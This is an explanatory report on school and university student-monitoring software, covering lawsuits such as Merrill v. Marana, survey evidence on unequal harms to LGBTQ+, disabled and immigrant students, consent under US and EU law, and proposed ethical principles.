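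In *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Education Next magazine, 2026), Joshua Dunn describes *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, a lawsuit about an email that a student never sent. The Arizona district requires every student to have a school Google account and uses Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly to monitor what students do online, on campus or off. It warns students that it scans all their email and may discipline them for what it finds.

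A high school student, whom court papers call N. M., got a bad grade in English. His mother suggested talking to the teacher, so he began an email on his school laptop. While drafting it, he typed and deleted several jokes. In the last one, written in capitals and mock slang, he threatened to shoot up the school unless he got a better grade. He read it aloud to his mother but never sent or saved it.

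The software captured the joke anyway, and the principal phoned his mother within the hour. The school suspended him, although he had no disciplinary record and she explained that he had been joking. After their appeals failed, the family sued. The case was before a state trial court when Dunn wrote about it in September 2026.

The phone call is easy to defend, because a principal who reads a threat to shoot up a school can't know that it is a joke and would be blamed for ignoring a real one. The suspension is harder to defend, because by then the school knew that the student had deleted the joke and had spoken to the only person who heard it. Dunn points out that N. M. did what schools should want students to do when he thought about what he had written and decided not to send it, but software that captures drafts can't take that decision into account.

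### How far a school's authority reaches

Dunn thinks N. M. has a strong case because of *Mahanoy Area School District v. B. L.*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision. B. L. was a Pennsylvania student who failed to make her school's varsity cheerleading squad and posted a vulgar message about it on Snapchat one weekend. The school suspended her from the junior squad for a year. The Court ruled that the suspension violated her First Amendment right to free speech.

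The Court gave three reasons why schools have less power over speech off campus:

- **Parents are in charge there.** A school can sometimes act in place of a student's parents, but rarely when the student is away from school.
- **Students need somewhere to speak freely.** If a school could punish speech both on and off campus, it would control everything a student says.
- **Schools should protect unpopular speech.** The Court called public schools "the nurseries of democracy", so they have an interest in students learning to use their freedom of speech.

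The first reason fits N. M.'s case unusually well, because his mother was there and heard the joke. The second applies to any product that scans students' writing around the clock.

But the Court recognised that schools may still need to act when off-campus speech involves severe bullying, threats aimed at teachers or students, or breaches of rules on schoolwork and computer use. The Marana district could argue that N. M. typed a threat on a school laptop, in a school account, after being warned that it would be read. His family could reply that a deleted sentence threatens nobody. B. L. had used her own phone and a private app, so her case does not settle which side is right.

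*Mahanoy* is also about punishment, not monitoring. A school could read everything its students write at home without violating the ruling, as long as it never disciplined anyone for it. Whether a school may read that writing depends mainly on the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

In 2025, current and former students in Lawrence, Kansas, sued the school district over its use of Gaggle, arguing that the scanning violated their rights to free speech and to freedom from unreasonable searches. Dunn reports that two students there were accused of uploading child pornography.

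Lurye reported that in Lawrence, Gaggle flagged photography students' pictures for nudity and the school called the students to the office. The software had already deleted the images from their school accounts, a measure meant to stop harmful images from spreading. As a result, only students who had kept copies on their own devices could show that it was a false alarm.

Earlier cases support both sides. Under *New Jersey v. T.L.O.*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a school search must be justified and reasonable in scope. *Beyond the Classroom* describes how courts have applied this differently to digital searches. In *State v. Gaul*, a court allowed a school to scan emails on its servers because it had notified students, while in *R.S. v. Minnewaska* the court recognised a student's right to privacy in personal social media messages. Monitoring a school account resembles *Gaul* when a student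 emails a teacher, but it is closer to *Minnewaska* when she uses the same account to write to a friend late at night.

### Held at gunpoint over a bag of chips

False alarms can be most dangerous when software looks for weapons, because armed police may respond within minutes. Ray and Boitey describe how, in 2025, AI software that analyses camera images flagged a bag of chips carried by Taki Allen, a 16-year-old in Baltimore County, Maryland, as a possible weapon. A police officer assigned to the school reviewed the alert and decided there was no threat, but the principal had already called the police. Officers pointed guns at Allen, made him kneel and handcuffed him. He later said his first thought was "was I about to die?"

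Companies often offer human review as the answer to false alarms. In this case the human reviewer was right, but police still responded. It would be safer to require the reviewer to confirm an alert before anyone calls the police. That would delay the response to a real weapon, which is why schools are tempted to call the police while the review is under way. A district could reduce the delay by having trained staff on duty to check images within seconds.

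Afterwards, the school system surveyed the community on whether to keep using the software, and council members proposed hearings on how it buys such technology. Ray and Boitey argue that the school system should have consulted people before installing the software. They also want vendors to publish error rates and provide independent test results before a district buys a product, so that the district does not discover the rate of false alarms "on a live student".

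### What families say about the effects

Researchers have rarely asked students how being flagged affected them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) interviewed 20 parents whose children had experienced consequences from monitoring. In its report *Off Task* (2023), the parent of a ninth grader said the experience had "kind of outed him" and called it "very traumatic". In another interview, described by LAist, the police were involved before the school told a mother that the software had flagged something on her son's device. The Center's president, Alexandra Reeve Givens (2026), told Congress that several parents described police responding to alerts outside school hours and then concluding that the student's online activity was allowed.

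These interviews show what can go wrong but not how often it does, because CDT chose families whom monitoring had already affected. The parents who felt closer to their child after an MMGuardian alert, or the Highline student who used the monitoring to ask for help, would describe it very differently.

The same flag can both help a student and expose them. A counsellor who reads a diary entry like the one by the gay teenager in Vancouver, Washington, may be the first adult to offer support. But the district often contacts parents immediately, and explaining why this student was upset could out them to the people they most feared telling. A school can reduce this risk by telling parents that their child is in distress without repeating what the child wrote.

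Monitoring can reveal other secrets besides sexual orientation. According to LA School Report, civil rights groups have warned that police in states with abortion bans could use monitoring data to identify young people seeking reproductive care. The warning concerned a possible use, not actual cases.

### Which students report the most consequences?

In the 2023–24 survey, 55 percent of LGBTQ+ students at monitored schools said that they or another student had got in trouble for something online, compared with 41 percent of other students. Eighteen percent of LGBTQ+ students knew of someone being outed, compared with 10 percent of other students, and the figure was highest among male LGBTQ+ students, at 24 percent. These experiences may help explain why only 38 percent of LGBTQ+ students at these schools were comfortable with monitoring, compared with 60 percent of others.

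The gap in outing has narrowed since 2021–22, when 29 percent of LGBTQ+ students knew of a case, according to Givens. It is also hard to interpret, because LGBTQ+ students probably have more LGBTQ+ friends and so are more likely to hear about an outing, even if outings are equally common at every school. This explanation is less convincing for the gap in getting in trouble, because students of any orientation can hear about someone getting in trouble.

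Students with disabilities, defined in the survey as those with an official plan for special education or accommodations, also reported more consequences. Among them, 33 percent knew of someone who got in trouble for how they reacted to being confronted, compared with 27 percent of students without a plan. They were also more likely to know of someone who had been outed (17 percent compared with 9 percent). Some disabilities make it harder to stay calm in a tense conversation, so students who have them may be more likely to be punished after a confrontation.

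The evidence on race is older. THE Journal reports that in 2021–22, 55 percent of Hispanic students and 48 percent of Black students said they or someone they knew had got in trouble because of a flag. Age may matter too. In 2023–24, 59 percent of teachers of grades 6 to 8 knew of a student who had got in trouble online, compared with 41 percent of high school teachers. This may be because younger students joke more carelessly or because their schools punish more readily.

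### Exposure, error and response

One group of students can suffer more consequences from monitoring than others for three reasons. Schools may monitor the group more (unequal exposure), the software may wrongly flag it more often (unequal error), or adults may respond to its flags more harshly (unequal response). Each has a different remedy. For example, better software would not help a student who gets more flags only because she does all her writing on a school laptop.

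Small differences between groups also multiply. Suppose that 1,000 students who have their own computers each write 20 private messages on school accounts, while 1,000 students who have only a school laptop each write 100. None of the messages is dangerous, and the software wrongly flags one in 5,000. The first group gets 4 false alarms and the second gets 20. If a quarter of the false alarms lead to a student being punished, the school punishes one student in the first group and five in the second. If the software also wrongly flags the second group's messages at twice the rate, and the school punishes students for half of that group's false alarms rather than a quarter, it punishes 20 students in the second group for every one in the first.

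The evidence is strongest for differences in **exposure** to monitoring. In 2021, 71 percent of teachers reported monitoring on school devices but 16 percent on personal ones, according to THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021). Students who can't afford their own computer therefore have less chance of writing in private. This gap remains, although more schools now monitor personal devices.

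In the 2024–25 survey, students at schools that monitor personal devices were more likely to report police contact, contact from immigration enforcement and trouble over a student's reaction, but not trouble over what a student did online. The survey can't show whether monitoring personal devices caused the difference, because most of these schools also monitor school devices, and they may respond more forcefully to what they find.

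Exposure also varies between schools. Ray and Boitey cite a 2025 study which found that surveillance technology was more common in large, urban high schools with more poor and minority students. Almost all American schools monitor online activity, so they probably differ more in their other technology, such as cameras and weapon detection. Some of the schools with more technology may have bought it because of violence, but false alarms are just as harmful to students when the need for protection is real.

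**Error** has the least evidence. *Beyond the Classroom* argues that monitoring software may treat the ordinary language of students of colour and LGBTQ+ students as offensive, and notes that Gaggle has flagged the words "gay" and "queer". The argument is plausible, because a list containing those words will flag gay students who write about their lives more often than straight students who do the same. Gaggle announced in 2023 that it had removed such terms, so this example is out of date, but a language model can learn a similar pattern from its training examples even if nobody lists the words.

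People outside the companies can't easily check whether monitoring software wrongly flags some groups of students more often than others. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* reports that most of the companies publish little or nothing about their algorithms, error rates or efforts to reduce bias. Researchers at the University of Louisville could compare exam-proctoring flags by skin tone because they had the recordings. Researchers could test activity monitoring in a similar way by giving trained reviewers flagged and unflagged messages from different groups of students, and having them judge which were worrying without knowing who wrote them. If the software flagged harmless messages from one group more often, that would be direct evidence of unequal error. CDT's surveys can't provide this evidence because they don't cover whether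 flags were correct.

There is some evidence, most of it indirect, on whether the **response** to flags differs between groups of students. *Off Task* found that special education teachers were more likely than other teachers to know of a student whom the police had contacted because of monitoring. So were teachers at Title I schools, which receive federal money because many of their students are poor. The police may respond to a larger share of flags at these schools, or the schools may have more flags.

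What happens after an alert also depends on who receives it, because a counsellor and a police officer can respond very differently to the same message. In Baltimore, according to LA School Report, GoGuardian alerts during school hours went to school police officers as well as to counsellors and principals. A student whose school sends alerts only to counsellors is less likely to meet the police over a false alarm, however accurate the software is.

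One Florida district shared students' grades and attendance records with the local police department, which used them to list potential future criminals. The students had not been accused of anything. Ray and Boitey warn that such a list can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Police treat the listed children as suspects, and the children come to distrust the police and withdraw, which may make them more likely to break the law. The school board ended the agreement after 30 organisations campaigned against it. The program predicted crime rather than monitoring students' activity, but it shows how school data can change the way police treat a child.

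### When the response is deportation

A flag on an immigrant student could affect the whole family, and could even lead to a parent's deportation. In 2024–25, 6 percent of teachers at monitored schools (about 43 of the 716 who answered) told CDT that immigration enforcement had contacted a student because of something the monitoring found. Some of these teachers may have been repeating a rumour or guessing how the authorities learned about the student.

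Schools also share information in other ways. In both 2023–24 and 2024–25, 17 percent of teachers said that their school or district had given student data such as grades, attendance and discipline records to immigration enforcement. Woelfel and Laird (2025), in *Education Leaders' Guide to Complying with Existing Student Privacy and Civil Rights*, urge administrators to follow privacy and civil rights law as immigration enforcement increases. In *Unique Civil Rights Risks for Immigrant K-12 Students* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology stresses that schools must protect students' rights whatever their immigration status.

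Twenty-three percent of teachers said their school records whether a student is undocumented. Laird and colleagues warn that collecting some kinds of immigration data could violate *Plyler v. Doe*, the 1982 Supreme Court decision that gives undocumented children the right to a free public education. None of these surveys shows whether monitoring software flags immigrant students more often than others. A school can still lower the risk by not recording immigration status, because it then has no record of it to hand over.

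## Can students and parents meaningfully consent to monitoring?

Students and parents usually can't meaningfully consent to monitoring, at least in K-12 schools. Many parents don't know that the school monitors their child, and students who do know can rarely refuse. American law mostly lets schools monitor students without asking anyone, and a Swedish regulator rejected parents' consent even though pupils could have refused. Schools therefore can't justify monitoring by pointing to a signed form, but the lack of meaningful consent doesn't show that monitoring is wrong, because schools do many things without consent.

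Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For school monitoring, that means a family must know what the software collects, who sees it and what the consequences could be. Their consent must be for a particular use, and they must be able to refuse without losing anything important and to change their mind later.

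### Do families know about it?

Laird and colleagues report that in CDT's 2025 surveys, only half of parents said their child's school monitors students' online activity, compared with 89 percent of teachers. A quarter of parents said it does not, and a quarter were unsure. If the teachers are right, more than four in ten parents of monitored children don't know about the monitoring. Some may have been told and forgotten, but parents who believe there is no monitoring can't be consenting to it.

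Most families have signed a form about using the school's device. In CDT's 2022 survey, cited by Citron, 92 percent of teachers said that a parent or student signs one. Only one in four teachers thought the form explained monitoring very effectively, and most students who had signed one didn't remember it mentioning tracking. Neither finding directly measures whether families understand the monitoring. A better test would be to ask parents, after they read the notice, whether the software runs at weekends and who receives an alert at midnight.

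Citron reports that a student who charges a phone by plugging it into a school laptop may expose the phone to monitoring. Few parents would guess this from a notice about school devices, even if they read it carefully. She also cites a survey by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in which 45 percent of parents said their school had given them no written information about its technology.

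A school that only gives notice of monitoring tells families what it will do without asking whether they agree. Some lawyers who advise schools think notice is enough. According to AALRR's *Monitoring Students' Online Activities*, a law firm's guide, students have no reasonable expectation of privacy on a district's devices, and districts usually tell families so in an acceptable use policy. Of 36 Rhode Island districts that the American Civil Liberties Union examined, 23 told students to expect no privacy, according to Citron. Such a notice may help a school in court, and it is fairer than monitoring students in secret.

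A notice can also go out of date. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, while students were suing it over its monitoring. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the district did not announce the change, so a family that had read everything the district published about Gaggle would still not have known which company was scanning its child's account. Student journalists who asked for the contracts waited months for a proper response. A federal judge later ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees because it had violated the state's open records law.

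### Can a family refuse?

Children have to attend school, and in many districts they can't do their homework without a school account. Using a personal laptop doesn't avoid monitoring if the software scans the account. A family that objects might have to give up the account, and the student's grades could suffer. An opt-out is only useful if the student can still do the work.

*'Clearly an issue of privacy'* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that seven parents sued the school board of Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, over new rules that removed their right to opt out of classroom devices. The dispute is about the devices rather than monitoring, but without that right, families can hardly refuse any monitoring software installed on them.

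Device forms also tend to cover too many purposes. A parent who agreed to software that looks for suicidal children has not agreed to its use for catching students who cheat with AI. Withdrawing consent is also difficult. Gaggle deletes incident records early only if the district asks, so a parent who changes their mind must first persuade the district to make the request.

### Who decides for a child in American law?

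Depending on the law and the child's age, the decision about monitoring may belong to a parent, to the school acting for the parent, or to the school alone.

| Federal law | Whom it protects | Whose consent monitoring needs |
|---|---|---|
| Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) | Students at schools that receive federal education money | Usually nobody's, if the vendor counts as a "school official" |
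| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) | Children under 13 who use commercial online services | A parent's, or the school's on the parent's behalf |
| Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) | Minors at schools that receive certain federal internet discounts | Nobody's, but the school must hold a public meeting on its internet safety policy |

**FERPA** requires a parent's written consent before a school releases records that identify a student. But it has 16 exceptions, according to testimony to a House committee by Venzke. The most important one for monitoring lets schools share records with "school officials", who can include outside companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026) sets out four conditions for a company to qualify:

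- The school decides that the company has a legitimate educational interest in the records.
- The company does a job that the school would otherwise give to its own employees.
- The school has direct control over how the company keeps and uses the records.
- The company follows FERPA's limits on using the records and passing them on.

A monitoring company can meet these conditions fairly easily. The Department of Education already accepts student safety as a suitable job for schools to outsource to police officers. A contract can establish direct control, and the company's standard terms of service are sometimes enough. The company may not sell the records or reuse them for another purpose, which does protect students. But FERPA's consent rule covers the release of records, not the scanning that creates them.

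Parents also can't sue a school for breaking FERPA. They can complain to the U.S. Department of Education, which can withhold federal money. The law requires schools to tell parents about their rights every year, but the department said in 2025 that many state and local agencies appeared not to be doing this properly.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gives parents more control. Companies must get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Parents can review the information, have it deleted and stop further collection. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission updated its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* to cover biometric identifiers, such as those used in facial recognition. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

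In schools, though, parents often never see the request for consent. K-12 Dive reports that districts may still consent in place of parents if the company uses the data only for educational purposes. The FTC had proposed adding this exception and other provisions on educational technology to the COPPA rule, but dropped them all to avoid conflicting with the Department of Education's planned changes to FERPA. According to *A view from DC*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the school's role under COPPA is generally agreed to be ambiguous.

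There is a good case for letting schools consent on parents' behalf. PIPC, a privacy organisation, argues in *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts* that parents would otherwise have to judge complicated risks for every product, and that teachers might give up on useful ones. It calls the FTC's reason for dropping a proposed exception for school consent "a flimsy excuse". Educators and technology companies praised the proposal, while some parent advocates criticised it, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Kids’ Privacy Rule Update Leaves EdTech, Students in Limbo* (2025). The case for school consent is stronger for a spelling app than for monitoring software. A school that has decided to monitor students is not a neutral judge of whether their parents would agree, and scanning a child's messages at night probably doesn't serve only an educational purpose.

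The Department of Education planned to propose changes to FERPA in September 2026, including new rules on sharing records with vendors, according to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026). Those rules could matter more to teenagers than COPPA, which protects only children under 13.

CIPA is the law that schools most often misread. It requires schools that receive the federal discounts to have an internet safety policy that includes monitoring what minors do online. Some school technology leaders told CDT that they had bought broad monitoring software partly because they thought the law required it, but CDT disagrees that it does. The law, passed in 2000, doesn't define monitoring, and members of Congress debating it talked about adults looking over a child's shoulder, long before there was software that scans documents in the cloud.

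The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the discount programme, and its guidance, *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, supports CDT's reading. It states that the law "does not require the tracking of Internet use by minors or adults". But it doesn't explain how monitoring differs from tracking, so a cautious district may buy more software than it needs rather than risk its funding. CDT (2021) asked the FCC to clarify the difference. EPIC, another privacy group, went further in *Reply Comments in Addressing the Homework Gap Through the E-Rate Program*, asking the FCC to prohibit monitoring of the wifi hotspots that schools lend to students.

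The misunderstanding affects consent because a school that thinks the law requires it to scan every account will tell parents they have no choice. A district could probably comply with the law by having teachers supervise screens in class or, as CDT suggests, by monitoring overall traffic on the school network instead of individual students.

### The Swedish school that asked first

In the best-known European case, an upper secondary school in Skellefteå, northern Sweden, asked for consent before testing facial recognition on 22 pupils for three weeks. A camera filmed them entering the classroom, and software compared the images with photographs registered beforehand. The school board said that taking attendance by hand took ten minutes of each lesson and that the system would save the school 17,280 hours a year.

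The board took more care than most. It stored the data on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked cupboard. Guardians gave explicit consent after learning what the trial was for and what data it would use. Teachers would record attendance the old way for anyone who declined, and pupils could withdraw at any time.

The Swedish data protection authority still ruled the consent invalid. It fined the board 200,000 kronor (about €20,000), according to its English summary, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). The full decision, Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), starts from a passage in the GDPR's preamble under which consent should not count where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if the organisation asking is a public authority. A regulator must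 therefore consider both whether people could say no and how far they depend on whoever is asking. Pupils depend on their school for grades, student finance and the chance of further study or a job.

The authority did not rule out consent at school. It cited a Swedish government inquiry's view that parents could agree to photographs for a school directory, for example. Attendance is different because schools have a legal duty to record it and the record has serious consequences for the pupil.

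The board also argued that recording attendance is a public duty, and that the GDPR can allow data processing for such a duty without consent. The authority agreed that recording attendance is a public duty, but found that no Swedish law explicitly allowed schools to use sensitive biometric data to do it. It also ruled that facial recognition was more intrusive than the purpose required, so the trial would have been unlawful even if the consent had been valid. The school appealed, and in June 2021 an appeal court in Stockholm agreed that the consent was not voluntary, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

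A rule based on the relationship between school and pupil can be applied without finding out whether any of the 22 pupils felt pressured. A school can't easily find that out, since a pupil who is afraid to refuse is also likely to be afraid to admit it. The decision can still seem paternalistic, because parents had agreed, the old roll call was still available, and the same reasoning would apply even if no pupil had felt pressured.

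The same reasoning would apply to activity monitoring, since a pupil depends on a school account at least as much as on the register. That wouldn't make all such monitoring illegal in Europe. Preventing a suicide is a much stronger reason than saving ten minutes of a lesson, and scanning text doesn't necessarily involve biometric data. But the school would need a legal basis other than parental consent and would have to show that the scanning was necessary. Many schools may not do this. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues write in *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) that GDPR enforcement is uneven and that consent in education is "frequently nominal rather than informed".

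### What can students agree to at 7, 15 and 20?

A seven-year-old can understand that a computer reads what she types and may tell a grown-up. She probably can't imagine that what she typed today might still be on record when she is 17. An adult has to decide for her, but the school can also ask for her assent, meaning her own agreement in addition to a parent's legal consent. American rules for research on children do not treat a child's failure to object as assent, and schools could do the same.

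Asking a child for assent forces the school to explain the software in words she understands, and may reveal that she is frightened of it. But her assent means little if the software runs regardless of her answer. In that case, it would be more honest for the school to say it is explaining a rule.

Most 15-year-olds can understand what monitoring does and have their own reasons to object to it. How much say the law gives them depends on where they live. Under the GDPR, young people can consent to ordinary online services at 16, or as early as 13 in countries that have lowered the age, although the unequal power between school and student is still a problem when a school asks for consent. In the United States, FERPA rights belong to the parents until the student turns 18 or starts college.

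This matters most when a teenager wants to keep something from the parents who hold those rights. FERPA lets parents inspect their child's education records, and the Department of Education said in 2025 that these include almost all information about a student that a school maintains. Records kept by a company acting for the school also count, so a diary entry in a monitoring company's file would seem to be included. A counsellor may tell parents only that their son is in distress, but if they ask for the record, the school might have to show them what he wrote.

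The US Supreme Court strengthened parents' position in *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), when it partly reinstated an order against California policies that stopped schools from telling parents about a child's gender transition without the child's consent. The Court concluded that the parents in the case were likely to win, based on their religious freedom and their right to direct their children's upbringing. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to influence later cases. The decision makes it riskier for an American school to promise a teenager confidentiality, although it was not about monitoring and doesn't establish that schools must volunteer whatever their software finds.

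Schools already disagree about what to tell parents. Laird and colleagues asked teachers about their school's policy when a student wants to use a different name or pronouns. Some policies require telling the parents, some forbid it without the student's permission, and others leave the decision to staff. Between 23 and 29 percent of teachers reported each policy.

Parents' claim to know a teenager's secret is stronger than the teenager's claim to keep it when the teenager may be in serious danger, because parents can't protect their child from something they don't know about. The teenager's claim is stronger when the secret endangers nobody, particularly if telling the parents would put the teenager at risk. Software can't reliably tell these situations apart, and a school has much less control over a secret once it is on file. Schools can avoid some of these conflicts by setting the software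 to flag only signs of serious danger and by promptly deleting harmless material it flags by mistake.

An adult university student can legally consent and holds their own FERPA rights, but a student who must accept a webcam or fail the course has little real choice, as Aaron Ogletree found when a proctor asked to see his bedroom. Universities can fix this more easily than schools can, by offering another way to take the exam. In Woldeab and Brothen's 2019 study, students could also use a testing centre, so the few who chose a webcam at home gave meaningful consent, at least if they could have reached the centre.

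### Is consent the wrong test?

Defenders of monitoring can reply that schools have never depended on consent. Teachers supervise the playground, mark essays and report suspected abuse without asking permission, and a school that needed every family's agreement could hardly function. Society gives schools this power partly because children can't always judge what is good for them, and some parents don't act in their children's interests.

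An opt-out could also exclude the students who most need protection. A parent who is hurting a child has a reason to refuse software that might reveal it. Suppose that 100 of a district's 10,000 students are in crisis and the software would find 80 of them. If 5 percent of all families opt out, but 20 percent of families of students in crisis do, the software could scan only 80 of those 100 students and would find 64, a fifth fewer. The true effect could be much smaller, because many parents who opt out may be attentive ones who care about privacy and would notice if their child were in trouble.

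This is a good argument against making everything depend on individual consent, but if a family can't refuse, the school has to justify monitoring on other grounds. The more the monitoring intrudes, the stronger the justification should be. A teacher who watches the playground needs little evidence, because watching does children almost no harm. Reading their private messages intrudes far more, so it needs stronger evidence. Citron argues that schools should not use surveillance software unless the company can show that the software makes students safer and limits the harm to privacy, free expression and equality. No company has yet produced convincing evidence that its product prevents suicides or violence.

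The case for acting without consent is also weaker outside school hours, when parents are back in charge and can decide whether they want software scanning their child's messages. A school could therefore reasonably supervise devices in class without asking, but scan them at night only if the family has agreed. Some children with abusive or neglectful parents would lose protection as a result, and the school would have to reach them in other ways, such as counsellors and tip lines.

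### Would better consent procedures help?

**Layered notice** puts the essentials on one page and links to the details. The first page would state what the software scans, at what hours, who sees a flag, and when the school calls the police. Students could also see a short reminder when they log in. This would cost little, and the Austrian experiment on privacy lessons gives little reason to fear that an honest explanation would silence students. But layered notice only improves what families know, and doesn't give parents a way to refuse the software.

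Letting families opt in to individual features would give them some real choices. A school might require live screen viewing in class but ask permission before scanning at night or on personal devices. Parents seem to want this kind of control. In CDT's 2025 survey, 72 percent of parents agreed that they should be able to opt their child out of classroom AI tools before teachers use them, compared with 43 percent of teachers.

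Schools can offer such choices only if companies let them turn features off. Parents from eight states sued Google in December 2026 to have its Gemini AI removed from its education products, according to Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). Protesters had earlier objected to a policy that let schools have Google Search only if they also enabled AI features. Neither the lawsuit nor the protest was about monitoring, but a district faces the same difficulty if its monitoring product comes as a single package. It would need to insist on being able to turn off each feature separately before signing the contract.

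**Consent that can change over time** suits children because they mature. A school could ask families again each year and whenever it changes vendors or adds a feature, and give the student more of the decision at around 13 and 16. If a family withdrew consent, the school could delete the student's old records unless it still needed them to protect someone. Families might sign annual forms without reading them, so a short form listing only what has changed would be better.

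A family's decision to opt out also cannot fully protect its child's privacy, because messages involve more than one person. If one student has opted out and a friend has not, the software will still scan the first student's messages when they arrive in the friend's account. This is a reason to make some of these decisions collectively.

Giving students a say in decisions about monitoring is the most direct way to make their consent meaningful. Citron reports that in 2022 only 39 percent of parents and 23 percent of students said anyone had asked for their input on monitoring. In the 2025 survey, one in five parents said their child's school had asked for their views on using AI. CIPA requires a public meeting before a school adopts its internet safety policy, and a district could use that meeting to present the monitoring software, its costs and its record of false alarms.

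Before students in Lawrence sued, editors of the high school newspaper spent months raising concerns about Gaggle, and administrators agreed to exempt student journalists to protect their confidential reporting. The students allege that the district never honoured the agreement, and a jury is due to hear the case in January 2027. Representatives therefore need some way to check that a school keeps its promises, such as a right to see the contract and the software's settings.

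Even a fair vote wouldn't amount to consent from everyone, because most students might accept monitoring that puts a few of them at much greater risk. LGBTQ+ students are much less comfortable with monitoring than their classmates, so a student council could approve the software by a clear majority even if most of the students with the greatest fear of being outed voted against it. Representation would work better if some protections, such as a ban on revealing a student's sexual orientation, were not open to a vote.

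## Which ethical principles have been proposed, and how would they decide a case?

Most published principles would allow schools and universities to monitor students only if they have a good reason, do it openly, use as little data as possible and leave important decisions to a person. Few would ban self-harm scanning or online proctoring outright. Applied strictly, though, the principles would stop a district from scanning accounts at night when no trained staff are on duty, and a university from imposing AI proctoring on students it could supervise another way.

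### Principles written for universities

Some of the earliest proposals concern learning analytics, the use of data about students and their activities to understand and improve teaching. Sharon Slade and Paul Prinsloo proposed six principles for it in 2013. The first is that education is a moral practice, so proof that an analysis raises results doesn't settle whether a university should use it. Students should be collaborators who agree to the use of their data and help to interpret it. Because people change, data should have an expiry date. Success has many causes and the data are always incomplete, so students who are predicted to fail should get a chance to prove the prediction wrong. Universities should be open about what they do with data and who can see it. The last principle is that universities must use data, because ignoring information that could help would be short-sighted.

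Slade and Prinsloo's framework would let a university predict who is likely to drop out and offer those students help, which they could decline once they understood the consequences. It would forbid secret tracking and labels that follow a student for years. Under its last principle, a university should also have a reason for not using useful data. Slade and Prinsloo accept that a benefit to many people can override consent in extreme cases, but they leave universities to decide which cases are extreme.

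Jisc's 2015 *Code of practice for learning analytics* turns similar ideas into procedures for British universities and colleges. Institutions normally ask for consent when proposing a particular intervention, and must clearly state any legal or safeguarding reasons for not letting a student opt out. Students can normally see the labels attached to them. Institutions must also design and review their systems so that knowing about the monitoring doesn't make students participate less or harm them in other ways. If students stopped posting in online discussions because staff were tracking them, the university would have to change its system. The code keeps analytics separate from assessment, so it doesn't cover exam proctoring.

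Jisc's *Code of practice for wellbeing and mental health analytics* sets stricter rules for software that looks for signs of poor mental health, including alerts about suicide risk. A health professional must be responsible for the system. Before switching it on, the university must have support ready and carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people whose data the system will use. The university must also weigh the harm of alerting staff about someone who needs no help against the harm of missing someone who does, and consider whether students flagged by mistake now need support too. The code recommends treating an objection as an opt-out.

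Of these codes, this one most closely fits the self-harm scanning that American schools do, although Jisc wrote it for universities and colleges. It would allow such a system but forbid a standing arrangement to send alerts to the police. A university may share health information only if the student consents, the recipient is providing the support, the law requires it, or it is a life-and-death situation and the student can't consent.

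*Good proctor or "Big Brother"?* (Coghlan, Miller and Paterson, 2020) is the fullest analysis of exam monitoring. Defenders of proctoring argue that invigilators have always watched students, so a webcam changes little. Coghlan and his co-authors reply that it should be compared to an invigilator who sits beside one student and stares at her for the whole exam. A remote proctor may also see her bedroom, pause the recording and watch it again alone. Some students mind this much more than others, and a university needs a stronger justification for imposing it on those who do.

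They also point out that an invigilator who sees two students whispering usually warns them at once, which stops the cheating without a formal charge. Staff who review a recording after the exam are too late to give a warning and can only decide whether to accuse someone.

Coghlan and colleagues still conclude that some forms of proctoring may be acceptable. In their view, a university that uses it should explain how it works, restrict students no more than it must and let them contest the result. They suggest that universities may want to take a stand against particularly invasive technology, and they worry about products that might one day rate students' honesty without letting them appeal. They admit it is hard to know whether the benefits of proctoring outweigh the risks.

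### Principles that reach into schools

The European Commission launched new guidance for teachers and school leaders on 5 March 2026, according to *European Commission publishes new Digital Education Guidelines* (2026) by ETUCE, the European teachers' union federation. Its *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026) are based on five considerations: human dignity, fairness, trustworthiness, academic integrity and justified choice. Justified choice means that a school community makes decisions together, openly and on the basis of evidence.

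The guidelines then list questions, such as whether the school has tested a tool for bias, whether the tool makes students anxious, and whether families can opt out where appropriate. An unsatisfactory answer doesn't necessarily rule out the tool, and may just mean that the school should ask the company for more information or add a safeguard. The guidelines are more demanding about data. They advise schools to list what they collect, ask whether less specific information would do, and keep the data for as short a time as possible.

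The guidelines are not binding, but they explain laws that are. They confusingly describe "behavioural monitoring" in schools as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, while their own list of high-risk uses includes only monitoring for prohibited behaviour during tests. Scanning messages for signs of self-harm may therefore not count as high-risk. The guidelines also state that the high-risk duties start in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them.

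UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021, is stricter. It rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance and calls for strict requirements on AI that monitors learners or predicts their behaviour. Monitoring software has to scan every pupil's writing to find children in danger, and a critic could argue that this is mass surveillance by definition. A district could reply that it looks only for those children and ignores the rest.

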